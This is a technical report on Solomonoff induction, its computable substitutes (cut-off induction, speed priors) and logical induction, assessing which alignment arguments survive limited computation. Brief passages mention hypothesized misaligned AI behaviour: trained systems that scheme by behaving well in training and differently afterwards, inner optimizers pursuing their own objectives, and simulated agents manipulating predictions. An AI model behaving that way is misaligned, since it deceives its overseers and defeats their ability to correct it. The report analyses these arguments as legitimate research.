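# Alignment arguments that rest on idealized induction, and what happens to them under limited computation

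## Solomonoff induction and what alignment arguments take from it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers and users intend. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe it as the problem of a human trying to build a system that will dependably help with the human's goals. This is difficult partly because engineers do not write out the behaviour of a modern AI system. Instead, a training process adjusts the system until it does well on a large stock of examples. Many different internal rules would do equally well on those examples but give different results on new ones. To work out which of these rules training finds, people who work on alignment have often turned to the theory of inductive inference, the study of how to get from past observations to predictions.

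The most general theory of that kind is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the source of the data, gives more weight to shorter programs, and rules out programs that the data contradict. No computer can carry out this procedure exactly, but its defenders value it as a standard. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) compare it to the exhaustive search that would play perfect chess, which nobody can run but which chess programs approximate with good results. Several alignment arguments model a capable AI system as this ideal predictor or something close to it. Whether this is justified depends on what the ideal is and which of its features each argument uses.

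### Programs as hypotheses

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. Its head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine once it has read a description of it. An ordinary computer is close to a universal Turing machine, except that its memory is finite. A program here is a string of 0s and 1s on the machine's input tape.

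For prediction, theorists use a machine with two one-way tapes, which *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) describes in detail. The machine reads its program and prints its output from left to right, and it cannot change a symbol once it has printed it. It can print forever, so a program can represent a data source that never stops, such as a thermometer that gives a reading every minute.

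The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate it with two thousand-digit numbers. The first is a thousand 9s, which a one-line loop can print. The second is random, and no program that prints it is much shorter than the number itself. The first number therefore has much lower complexity, although both are the same length.

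The Solomonoff prior assigns a probability to every string x by adding up all the programs that could have produced it:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum counts only minimal programs, those that would no longer print x if they lost their last bit, so that a program padded with useless bits is not counted repeatedly. Hutter's *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines the same M(x) more intuitively, as the probability that the machine's output starts with x when fair coin flips fill its input tape. Short programs get more weight because a larger share of random inputs begins with them. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−10), and a particular 11-bit program half as often.

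### Predicting the next bit

If x is the data so far, the ideal reasoner assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being a 1. Here M(x1) is the total weight of the programs whose output starts with x followed by a 1, and M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output starts with x.

Suppose only two programs matter. Program A is 10 bits long and program B is 13, so their weights are 1/1024 and 1/8192, a ratio of 8 to 1. The data so far has not changed this ratio because both programs have reproduced it perfectly. If A outputs a 1 next and B outputs a 0, the predicted probability of a 1 is 8/9. The next bit of data then eliminates whichever program got it wrong. If that bit is a 0, A is eliminated permanently, even if it had output thousands of earlier bits correctly, and B gets all the weight.

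The full sum also contains infinitely many other programs. Some are patched copies of A, which behave like A up to this point and then do something else. A patch adds bits because the program must specify when to switch and to what. If the shortest patch that fits the new data adds 5 bits, patched A has 15 bits, and B has four times the weight of patched A. The length of a patch depends partly on how many bits it takes to specify the time of the switch. Rathmanner and Hutter show that after n 1s, the probability M assigns to a 0 is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. A 0 is therefore more likely after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093, though very unlikely in both cases, because 1,000,000 can be specified in fewer bits.

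Hypotheses can also be probabilistic, in which case a failed prediction lowers a hypothesis's weight without eliminating it. Let A give a 1 the probability 0.9 and let B give it 0.1, with the same starting odds of 8 to 1. The combined probability of a 1 is (8 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1)/9, or about 0.81. If a 0 arrives, each weight is multiplied by the probability that its hypothesis gave to a 0, and the odds become 0.8 to 0.9, which puts B slightly ahead. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, and a mixture of probabilistic hypotheses, each with weight 2^(−K), agrees with M up to a constant factor.

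### Dominance and the regret bound

The theory's guarantees all come from one elementary fact about mixtures. Let each hypothesis h have a prior weight w(h), let h(x) be the probability that h gives to the data x, and let the mixture m(x) be the sum of w(h)·h(x) over all hypotheses. No term in the sum is negative, so the whole is at least as large as any one term:

m(x) ≥ w(h)·h(x), for every hypothesis h and every string x.

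The mixture dominates each member h, meaning it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that h gives it. For the Solomonoff prior, this fraction is 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the length of the shortest program that computes h.

Turning this into a statement about prediction takes a measure of error. Under logarithmic loss, a predictor that gave probability p to the bit that actually came pays −log p. With logarithms to base 2, a prediction of 1/2 costs one bit, and the 1/9 that the two-program mixture gave to a 0 would cost about 3.2 bits. Added up over a sequence, the losses come to minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence. The regret of the mixture against h is its total loss minus the total loss of h. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the proof that this regret stays below a constant, and it needs two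 lines:

regret = −log m(x) + log h(x) = −log [m(x)/h(x)]

≤ −log [w(h)·h(x)/h(x)] = −log w(h).

Because program B has prior weight 2^(−13), the mixture's total log loss is at most 13 bits more than B's, whether the data are a hundred bits long or a trillion.

The bound holds on every sequence, whether or not h or any other hypothesis is true, but it guarantees only that the mixture will do nearly as well as its best member. Guaranteeing correct predictions requires a further assumption, called realizability, that the true process is one of the hypotheses. Under this assumption, the predictions of M converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. For a sequence x with no randomness, M makes at most about K(x) wrong predictions.

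Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the predictor is not guaranteed to make fewer than m errors in the first m steps. A bound on total errors also doesn't specify when they will occur. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a source that repeats one image of about a million bits. The total bound allows roughly a million errors, but once the image has been shown in full, a second theorem, which takes the past data into account, allows only a handful more. A source may also behave simply for a very long time and then switch to something complicated. The total bound still holds, but it doesn't indicate when the switch will happen. It therefore offers little reassurance about a single disastrous error late in a system's life.

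### The choice of machine

All these lengths depend on the universal machine that reads the programs, just as the length of an ordinary program depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that K on U and K on V differ by at most c for every string. This is because U can run V's programs after reading a fixed-length interpreter for V. The constant matters less as the data grow.

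That reassurance depends on choosing the machines first and letting the data grow afterwards. Sterkenburg observes that if the string is fixed first and the machines are chosen afterwards, the difference can be "literally anything". For any string, however complicated, some universal machine prints it from a one-bit program. A difference of c bits in length means a factor of up to 2^c in prior probability, so a 100-bit interpreter, about the length of a dozen characters of text, allows a factor of about 10^30. A much smaller difference can reverse the odds in the worked example. On a machine where A takes 12 bits and B takes 11, the odds change from 8 to 1 for A to 2 to 1 for B.

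Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as "more of a philosophical nuisance" that arises only with machines that someone has rigged. They propose to admit only natural machines, those with a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine, but concede that choosing the reference machine raises the same question again. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), runs into the same problem. "Nuisance" seems a fair word for long-run prediction, because enough data will outweigh any fixed number of bits, but not for an argument that compares two hypotheses that agree on all the data so far. The data then can't favor either hypothesis, so the comparison depends entirely on the choice of machine. Alignment arguments often have this form, comparing an AI system that means well with one that behaves identically in training and differently afterwards.

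More data may not help an agent that acts, either. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, Hutter's extension of Solomonoff induction to an agent that chooses actions to earn reward. They take an arbitrary computable policy and build a universal prior that puts about half its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent deviates. An agent with this prior follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Following the policy produces no evidence against the threat, so the agent's data never correct the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions the usual remedy of making the agent explore, for instance by sometimes acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis.

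Researchers also disagree about whether simplicity matters in the theory. Rathmanner and Hutter find in M a fundamental justification for Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference. Sterkenburg replies that good prediction comes from dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis have some positive weight. Sterkenburg is right about the mathematics, because the two-line proof above does not use program length. In an infinite list, nearly all the long programs must still have very little weight, since at most a thousand hypotheses can each have a weight of 1/1000 or more. But this does not settle which of two particular hypotheses deserves the larger weight.

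### Five properties to check for

An argument that starts from an ideal predictor may depend on any of five properties of that predictor. We can test the argument by identifying which of these properties it needs and checking whether the learner it describes has them.

Solomonoff induction weights each program by 2^(−length), regardless of its running time. A program that simulates a universe for a billion years before it prints its first bit therefore gets the same weight as an equally long program that prints immediately. An alignment argument relies on this if its crucial hypothesis is short but slow.

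Solomonoff induction also assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the reasoner's hypotheses. The Solomonoff prior covers every computable process, but the ideal reasoner is not computable, so a world that contains it, or anything equally powerful, lies outside its hypotheses. Limited learners have a simpler version of this problem. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent inside the world is smaller than the world and cannot hold a complete and accurate model of it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) applies an earlier theorem about sequences in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, while an adversary picks the remaining bits by an uncomputable rule. On some of these sequences, the universal mixture never settles into predicting the repeats with confidence, though a person would spot the pattern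 quickly. Rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to one fixes the problem when the learnable part is deterministic, but whether it does so for noisy patterns is an open question.

Two more properties follow directly from the theorems above. Simplicity is fixed only up to a constant, so an argument that relies on a gap in complexity depends on how large that constant could be compared with the gap. Predictions also converge eventually, but an argument that relies on this depends on how long convergence takes and whether a single late error would be tolerable.

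The last property is that the ideal reasoner's hypotheses predict the observer's own inputs and do not simply describe the world. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes' separation of mind and matter, and compare it to a person playing a video game who watches the screen from outside. To be a hypothesis for such an observer, a program that simulates physics completely and correctly must also specify where in the simulated world to read the data, such as which camera or memory cell, and those instructions make the program longer. This report calls such hypotheses Cartesian. An argument that depends on the length these instructions add applies only to learners that have to locate themselves in this way.

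*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that agents inside simulated worlds could manipulate the predictions, and this argument depends mostly on free running time and Cartesian hypotheses. The worry that training will produce inner optimizers, which are learned programs that search for ways to meet objectives of their own, depends on free running time and a preference for short programs. Simplicity arguments that trained systems will scheme, behaving well in order to pursue other goals later, depend on a fixed notion of simplicity, as does the hope that simplicity can single out human values. The safety guarantees for Bayesian learners depend on realizability and convergence.

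## What is lost when prediction must be computable

No computer, however fast, can run Solomonoff induction. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that every predictor a computer can run fails on some sequence that a computer can produce. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to give induction a formal logic. Putnam argued that a universal method of prediction should eventually pick up every computable pattern and should also be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it, but his proof shows that no method can meet both conditions.

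### Putnam's construction

For any computable predictor, we can build a computable sequence on which it does no better than a fair coin. We choose the sequence one bit at a time by running the predictor on the bits so far. If it gives a 1 a probability below 1/2, the next bit is a 1. Otherwise, the next bit is a 0. The predictor never gives more than 1/2 to the bit that comes next, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step. The sequence is computable because a program can run the predictor and apply this rule. Used as a predictor, that program has no loss on the sequence, so the original predictor's regret against it grows without limit.

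The resulting sequence can be very simple, as it is for Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating probabilities from counts. The rule gives the next bit a probability of (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of bits so far + 2) of being 1. Before any data this is 1/2, so the construction prints a 0. The probability falls to 1/3, so the next bit is a 1, which brings it back to 1/2, and so on. The result is 010101..., an obvious pattern that the rule never learns. Adding a hypothesis for alternating bits would fix this, but the new rule would still be computable, so it would fail on a different sequence.

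*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same construction to prove that the Solomonoff prior M is not computable. If M were computable, it would give the first t bits of its own diagonal sequence a probability of at most 2^(−t). But some program of fixed length would print that sequence, so by dominance M would also give those bits at least a fixed positive probability, whatever the value of t. These two bounds contradict each other for large t.

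### Solomonoff and Levin's way round

A mixture of all computable probability distributions would meet Putnam's first condition. But as Sterkenburg explains, no computer can list these distributions, because no general procedure can tell which programs print forever and which get stuck. Solomonoff noticed in 1964 that this mixture is not computable. The mathematician Leonid Levin later gave a precise version of a workaround, which includes the programs that get stuck so that a computer can list all programs without checking any of them.

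One drawback is that M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), because some programs print x and then nothing more. In return, a computer can approximate M(x) from below. It runs all programs in parallel and, whenever one finishes printing x, adds 2^(−the program's length) to its estimate. The estimate never falls and converges to M(x). Putnam's argument does not apply to the wider class of distributions that can be approximated from below, and M both belongs to this class and dominates it.

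Prediction, however, requires the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and a ratio of two rising estimates can move either way. Suppose the estimate of M(x) has reached 0.010 and that of M(x1) has reached 0.009, so the predicted probability of a 1 is 90%. If slow programs with a total weight of 0.020 then finish printing x and follow it with a 0, the prediction drops to 30%. Other programs may later push it up again. Leike and Hutter prove that these predictions are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but nothing shows how close the current estimate is. They liken such a program to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any point to get an answer. The answer will be good if the program has run for long enough, but the user doesn't know how long that is.

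Anyone using the method would therefore need a rule for when to stop. Sterkenburg points out that if the rule is computable, the rule and the program together make a computable predictor, which has its own diagonal sequence. If the rule is not computable, nobody can follow it. A stronger machine that can look up whether any ordinary program halts would not help, because Putnam's construction also works against predictors that run on that machine, and at every level above it.

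### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders of Solomonoff induction cannot combine two of their usual replies to critics. They usually reply that the predictions of any two universal machines converge when critics object that predictions depend on the choice of machine, and that computable approximations exist when the objection is that nobody can compute the predictions.

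The convergence reply works because the Solomonoff priors of two machines dominate each other, so neither gives probability zero to any event to which the other gives positive probability. A 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins then implies that their disagreements vanish as the data grow, except on a set of sequences to which both give probability zero. Computable approximations do not dominate each other in this way, because each gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, while another may give that sequence positive probability.

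In a simple case adapted from one of Neth's, predictor F treats every bit as a fair coin toss, while predictor G puts half its weight on the fair coin and half on the hypothesis that every bit will be 0. After ten 0s, G assigns 99.9% probability to every bit being 0. F still assigns that hypothesis probability 0 and gives the next bit a 1/2 chance of being 0. Further 0s widen the gap. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart (2018) that generalizes this. If one prior gives positive probability to something another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement on shared evidence.

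Defenders of Solomonoff induction could accept only approximations that agree about which sequences have probability zero. But every computable prior rules out some computable sequence, so all the accepted approximations would rule out the same one, even though Solomonoff induction was supposed to need no assumption beyond computability. Defenders could also say that a reasoner's real probabilities are the uncomputable ones and that the approximations are just tools for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical system could hold uncomputable probabilities, since it can only represent and act on a computable prior. That doubt seems right for any AI system someone might build.

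The dilemma concerns what the theory guarantees, and it does not show that approximations will keep disagreeing on ordinary data. If two approximations both give positive weight to the true process, both converge to it and so to each other. F and G disagree forever only because F excludes the true process. Persistent disagreement is therefore a risk when at least one approximation excludes the true process from its hypotheses.

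### Whether "approximation" means anything

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that the uncomputable prior could still serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for practical systems. Sterkenburg replies that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to it, given a suitable universal machine and suitable limits. One such predictor always expects the last bit to repeat. Someone could design a universal machine that runs this predictor on every short program and runs anything else only on programs longer than some limit. If we cut off the Solomonoff prior for that machine at the limit, only the bad predictor remains, though any other program is included again once the limit is high enough. We therefore can't infer anything about a system's predictions from the fact that it approximates Solomonoff induction unless we also know the machine and the limits. Sterkenburg directs this argument partly at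 researchers who liken trained neural networks to Solomonoff induction.

Advocates can answer by fixing an ordinary machine in advance, one that gives the bad predictor no special advantage. Larger limits then only add hypotheses, so the approximation improves in a definite sense. But any argument for choosing that machine has to come from outside the theory, because all universal machines have the same long-run guarantee, and every computable approximation loses it. Sterkenburg thinks that such an argument would be an argument for a particular inductive bias, and that the general advice to approximate the ideal amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible.

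The comparison between Solomonoff induction and perfect chess, which defenders like, is weaker than it looks because the Solomonoff prior gives a different standard for each universal machine used to define it. In chess, exhaustive search settles whether a move wins, so every program can be judged by the same standard. A practical predictor needs guarantees of its own, and several computable substitutes for Solomonoff induction have them.

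### Cut-off induction

The simplest substitute limits the length of programs and the time they may run. *From SLT to AIT*, a post written at the AI company Goodfire, analyses a version that also limits memory. Given a length limit N and a time limit T, every string of N bits is a program with prior weight 2^(−N), and the machine halts any program still running after T steps. The programs output probabilities, and Bayesian updating reweights the programs as data arrive. Short programs still get more weight, because a 20-bit program behaves the same way whatever unused bits follow it. There are 2^(N−20) strings that begin with that program, and their total weight is 2^(−20).

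The regret bound survives in a restricted form. For every program P that fits within the limits, on any data,

total log loss of cut-off induction ≤ total log loss of P + length of P in bits.

The proof is the same as for ideal induction, but it gives no bound against the true process when that process does not fit within the limits. Suppose the best program within the limits is 40 bits long and does worse than the true process by an average of 0.01 bits per prediction. After a million predictions, the bound allows cut-off induction to be 10,040 bits worse than the true process. Finding the program accounts for 40 of those bits, and the other 10,000 come from the limits and keep growing with further predictions.

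The procedure requires a lot of computation. With N = 50, there are about 1.1 × 10^15 strings to try. If each may run for a million steps, a single prediction takes up to about 10^21 steps, or 19 minutes on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second. With N = 60 it takes up to 13 days, and with N = 100 up to about 40 billion years. Yet 50 bits is only about six characters of text, far too little for anything like a weather model. Although cut-off induction is computable, it is mainly useful for thinking about other learners.

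Putnam's construction still applies. The program that runs cut-off induction and prints the less likely bit can be short, but it needs roughly 2^N × T steps for each bit, so the time limit excludes it.

It may be possible to get such predictions without trying every program. Solomonoff suggested a time-bounded version of induction in 1964, and Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, study how hard it must be to compute. Earlier work had linked this question to one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and on which much of cryptography depends. Efficient prediction that works for most efficient sources is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. For example, a cipher with a secret key is a fast program whose output looks random to anyone without the key, so a predictor that quickly learned such programs would break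 the cipher.

Hirahara and Nanashima give an algorithm that learns to predict any efficient source, provided that NP problems, whose solutions are quick to check, are also easy to solve on average. Its predictions are within ε of the true probabilities on all but a fraction δ of rounds, after a number of observations proportional to s/(ε²δ), where s is the length of the source's program. For a 1,000-bit program with ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about a million observations, up to a constant factor. But if secure cryptography is possible, some short, fast programs produce data that no efficient algorithm can predict.

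Two other proposals limit computation differently. AIXI-tl, Hutter's bounded version of the agent AIXI, also limits length and time. But it searches for proofs that a policy's estimate of its own reward is sound, whereas cut-off induction averages predictions without proofs. *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, by Zimmermann and Cremers, sets no numerical time limit. In its theory, a sequence is learnable if a chosen axiom system can prove that some function bounding the running time of the sequence's generator always returns a value.

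### Penalties on running time

A speed prior lets slow programs stay in the mixture at reduced weight. Levin's complexity measure Kt charges for time as well as length:

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t(p, x), over all programs p that print x.

Here |p| is the length of p in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling the running time has the same effect as adding one bit to the program.

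Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this idea into a prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, starting from the postulate that all data taking longer than t to compute should together have prior probability inversely proportional to t. The definition uses an algorithm called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i it runs every program of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so shorter programs get more time. The speed prior is then

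S_Fast(x) = the sum over i of 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−|p|) over the programs that print x in phase i).

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that up to a constant factor this equals the sum of 2^(−2|p|)/t(p, x) over all programs that print x. They propose a variant that counts length only once:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|)/t(p, x), over all programs p that print x.

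The choice between them can change which program gets more weight. Suppose program A has 20 bits and takes 2^40 steps (about a trillion), while program B has 50 bits and takes 2^10 steps (about a thousand). The Solomonoff prior favours A by a factor of 2^30. Under S_Kt, both have weight 2^(−60). Under S_Fast, A has weight 2^(−80) and B has 2^(−110), so A is again favoured by 2^30, because the second penalty for length cancels the penalty for time. Cut-off induction with N = 50 and T at a million steps excludes A and keeps B.

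Dominance weakens under both speed priors, because a program's weight falls as it takes more steps to print more data. For a program that prints n bits in n³ steps, the S_Kt predictor's regret is at most |p| + 3 log₂ n. The second term is about 60 bits after a million bits of data and 90 after a billion. Filan and colleagues prove that the S_Kt predictor makes at most logarithmically many errors on any deterministic sequence that a program can print in polynomial time. For noisy sources with efficiently computable probabilities, its expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that uses the true probabilities by at most about √(n log n), which is negligible per prediction in the long run. They also prove the deterministic result for S_Fast, but whether S_Fast succeeds on noisy sources is an open question.

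Filan and colleagues give methods for approximating both priors, which take exponential time for S_Fast and doubly exponential time for S_Kt, though S_Fast needs only polynomial time on sequences that can themselves be printed efficiently. They use Putnam's argument to show that no polynomial-time method can work in general. If one existed, its diagonal sequence, in which each bit is the opposite of the one predicted, would also be computable in polynomial time. The predictor would then get every bit wrong on a sequence where the theorem allows only logarithmically many errors. Filan and colleagues observe that these predictors all succeed on some class of computable sequences and "therefore none are in that class". Logical inductors only have to withstand efficient betting strategies, but they also take longer to compute than those strategies.

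### Which properties survive

Both substitutes change most of the five properties that alignment arguments borrow from the ideal.

| Property of the ideal | Cut-off induction | Speed priors |
|---|---|---|
| Running time is free | Free up to T steps, forbidden after that | No, each doubling halves a program's weight |
| The truth is among the hypotheses | Only if it fits within N and T | Yes if it is computable, but its weight shrinks as its running time grows |
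| Simplicity is fixed up to a constant | Roughly, if the limits leave enough room | Partly, because a new machine also changes running times |
| Predictions converge to the truth | Only if the truth fits within the limits | Shown only for efficient sources, and for S_Fast only if they are also deterministic |
| Hypotheses predict the observer's inputs | Yes | Yes |

The largest change for cut-off induction is the loss of realizability. A time limit usually excludes exact physics, since a program that tracked every particle in a room would need far more steps than any practical T allows. The remaining hypotheses are approximations that run within the limit, much as a weather model tracks pressure and temperature on a grid instead of individual molecules. The bound is then only as good as the best of these approximations. *From SLT to AIT* notes that people do predict many things well with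 feasible amounts of computation, and acknowledges that it has no explanation for this.

In principle, a speed prior still gives weight to an exact simulation of physics. Under S_Kt, a simulation that takes 10^100 steps loses only about 332 bits to the time penalty. This matters for proposals to use speed priors against hypotheses that simulate manipulative agents. In practice, anyone who computes the prior has to stop FAST after some phase k, which excludes every program for which |p| + log₂ t exceeds k. Any approximation that someone could run would therefore omit the simulation.

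Cut-off induction can also make the set of hypotheses depend on the universal machine. The interpreter uses time and memory as well as bits, so a program that only just fits within the limits on one machine may not fit on another. Two people with equal limits but different machines can therefore have different sets of hypotheses, as Neth describes.

The ideal reasoner makes a finite total number of errors on any computable sequence, while the speed-prior bounds allow errors to continue forever at a falling rate. Cut-off induction has a finite regret bound against each program within its limits, but this bound, like the ideal reasoner's, allows a disastrous prediction late in the sequence. A regret of 40 bits allows one prediction, at any time, to give the actual outcome a probability of 2^(−40) when the comparison program gave it probability 1.

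The hypotheses remain Cartesian under both substitutes, but the extra bits for locating the observer may matter less. Under a tight time limit, most surviving programs would predict a camera's next reading directly from its earlier ones, so they would not need to specify where the camera is.

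## Logical induction, a theory of reasoning with limited computation

Cut-off induction and speed priors exclude slow programs or give them less weight, but neither offers a way to guess a slow program's output before it finishes running. Yet people often make sensible guesses about calculations they haven't done. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi can reasonably assign a probability of about 10% to its being a 7.

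Standard probability theory does not allow this uncertainty about the digit, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Logical Induction*. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be equally certain that the digit is a 7. An ideal Bayesian reasoner therefore knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A bounded reasoner does not, and its uncertainty about unfinished calculations is called logical uncertainty. More thinking can remove it without any new observation, which is not true of uncertainty about a coin toss.

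Some earlier proposals applied the law only after someone had proved that A implies B, which leaves open what the probabilities should be before then. Garrabrant and colleagues start instead from the Dutch book argument, a standard defence of probability theory. According to this argument, a reasoner whose probabilities break the laws will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. A bookmaker can offer such bets after learning just one logical fact that the reasoner has not worked out, so only a logically omniscient reasoner would be safe from every bookmaker. *Logical Induction* weakens the requirement. It considers only bookmakers with limited computation, and requires only that none of them can win without limit while risking a bounded amount.

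### Prices, traders and exploitation

The theory treats probabilities as prices in a market. On day n, each sentence φ of a formal language has a price P_n(φ) between $0 and $1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved sentences. For example, the list on day n might contain every sentence that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

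A trader is a program that produces a strategy each day for buying and selling shares in response to the prices so far, including that day's. It is efficient if the time it takes to write the day-n strategy grows no faster than some polynomial in n. The prover may take a very long time to settle a sentence, or may never settle it, so the theory needs a way to value shares in the meantime. It calls a world plausible on day n if it assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that fits the prover's list so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the set

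{value of the trader's holdings after day n in world W, for every day n and every world W plausible on day n}

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets it.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover lists the sentence on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 by then. It gains 50 cents every day afterwards, so it exploits the market. Traders can also profit from sentences that the axioms never settle. Suppose the prover lists "φ or ψ" but can settle neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

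### How the algorithm finds prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for any theorem prover by giving an algorithm that computes one. The algorithm needs a list of all efficient traders, but no general procedure can identify which programs run in polynomial time. It therefore lists every pair of a program and a polynomial f, and stops the program after f(n) steps on day n. A program that has not produced a valid strategy by then makes no trade that day. Trader number k starts on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any given day.

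Some traders would run up unlimited losses. The algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down each copy's trades so that the copy cannot lose more than its budget in any plausible world. It then combines all the copies into one supertrader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b weight 2^(−k−b). The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the supertrader cannot lose more than that. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the supertrader would too, because it would collect a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited winnings and lose at most $2 on the others. This resembles the way a mixture dominates each of its members.

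The algorithm then looks for prices at which the supertrader cannot profit. Suppose we raised the price of every sentence it would buy and lowered the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because traders must use continuous strategies, in which a small change in prices makes only a small change in trades, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that this adjustment would leave some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the supertrader buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that already cost $0, so it cannot gain in any world. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the supertrader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Its total gains are therefore at most $1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

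Continuity matters most for sentences about the market itself. One such sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at any other price would profit whatever the price was. A continuous strategy that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle at that price. Given one such sentence for each day n, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 50 cents as n grows.

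### Pricing digits of pi

An efficient trader could compute the nth digit of pi by day n, so an example about unknown digits needs positions that grow much faster. Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function. Let φ_n be the sentence "the digit of pi in position Ack(n, n) is a 7". The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, but the fourth has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. A program can write φ_n quickly, but computing the digit would take far too long. Suppose a tenth of these digits are 7s and the traders cannot predict which ones.

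If the market kept pricing φ_n at 20 cents on day n, a trader could sell one share, wait for the prover to settle the digit, and then sell a share in the current day's sentence. Over 1,000 such sales, the trader would take in $200 and pay out about $100. It would have only one unsettled share at a time, so its risk would stay bounded while its profits grew, and it would exploit the market. A trader that bought shares would do the same if the price stayed well below 10 cents. The price of φ_n on day n must therefore converge to 10 cents. The price of each φ_n moves to $0 or $1 only later, when the prover settles that digit.

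The general theorem applies to any sequence of sentences that a program can generate efficiently, that the axioms can prove or disprove, and that is pseudorandom with frequency p. For such a sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to p. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the long-run frequency of true sentences is p, both in the whole sequence and in any subsequence that traders could pick out, even by using the market's own prices.

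Other traders make the prices consistent with each other. If shares in the ten possible values of a digit cost 95 cents in total, a trader can buy one of each and be sure of getting $1 back, without knowing anything about pi. The sum of the ten prices for each day's digit must therefore converge to $1.

### The main theorems

The theorems hold for every logical inductor over a consistent set of axioms, not only the algorithm above. The price of every sentence φ converges to a limit, P_∞(φ). If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

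The limiting prices are coherent, meaning they form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. Every theorem has a limiting probability of 1, and every refutable sentence has a limiting probability of 0. If the axioms rule out φ and ψ both being true, then P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ). Sentences that the axioms leave undecided have limits strictly between 0 and 1.

A much simpler procedure would also end up certain of all theorems: give every sentence a probability of 0 until the prover lists it, then switch to 1. Logical inductors do better because they learn patterns before the proofs arrive. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, then

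P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n → ∞,

however long the proofs are. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this for all inputs at once. They can prove it for any single input, because the proof can just follow the program's steps. Even if the proof for input n does not appear until day 2^n, the price of the nth claim will be close to $1 on day n once n is large enough. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to start trusting the others.

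Logical inductors are also calibrated, in a qualified sense. The result applies to an efficiently generated sequence of sentences that the axioms can settle, with the nth sentence priced on day n, when infinitely many of those prices are between a and b. If the fraction of the sentences with those prices that are true converges, its limit is between a and b. If the fraction does not converge, it still returns infinitely often to the interval or arbitrarily close to it. (The formal statement softens the interval's edges to keep the traders' strategies continuous.)

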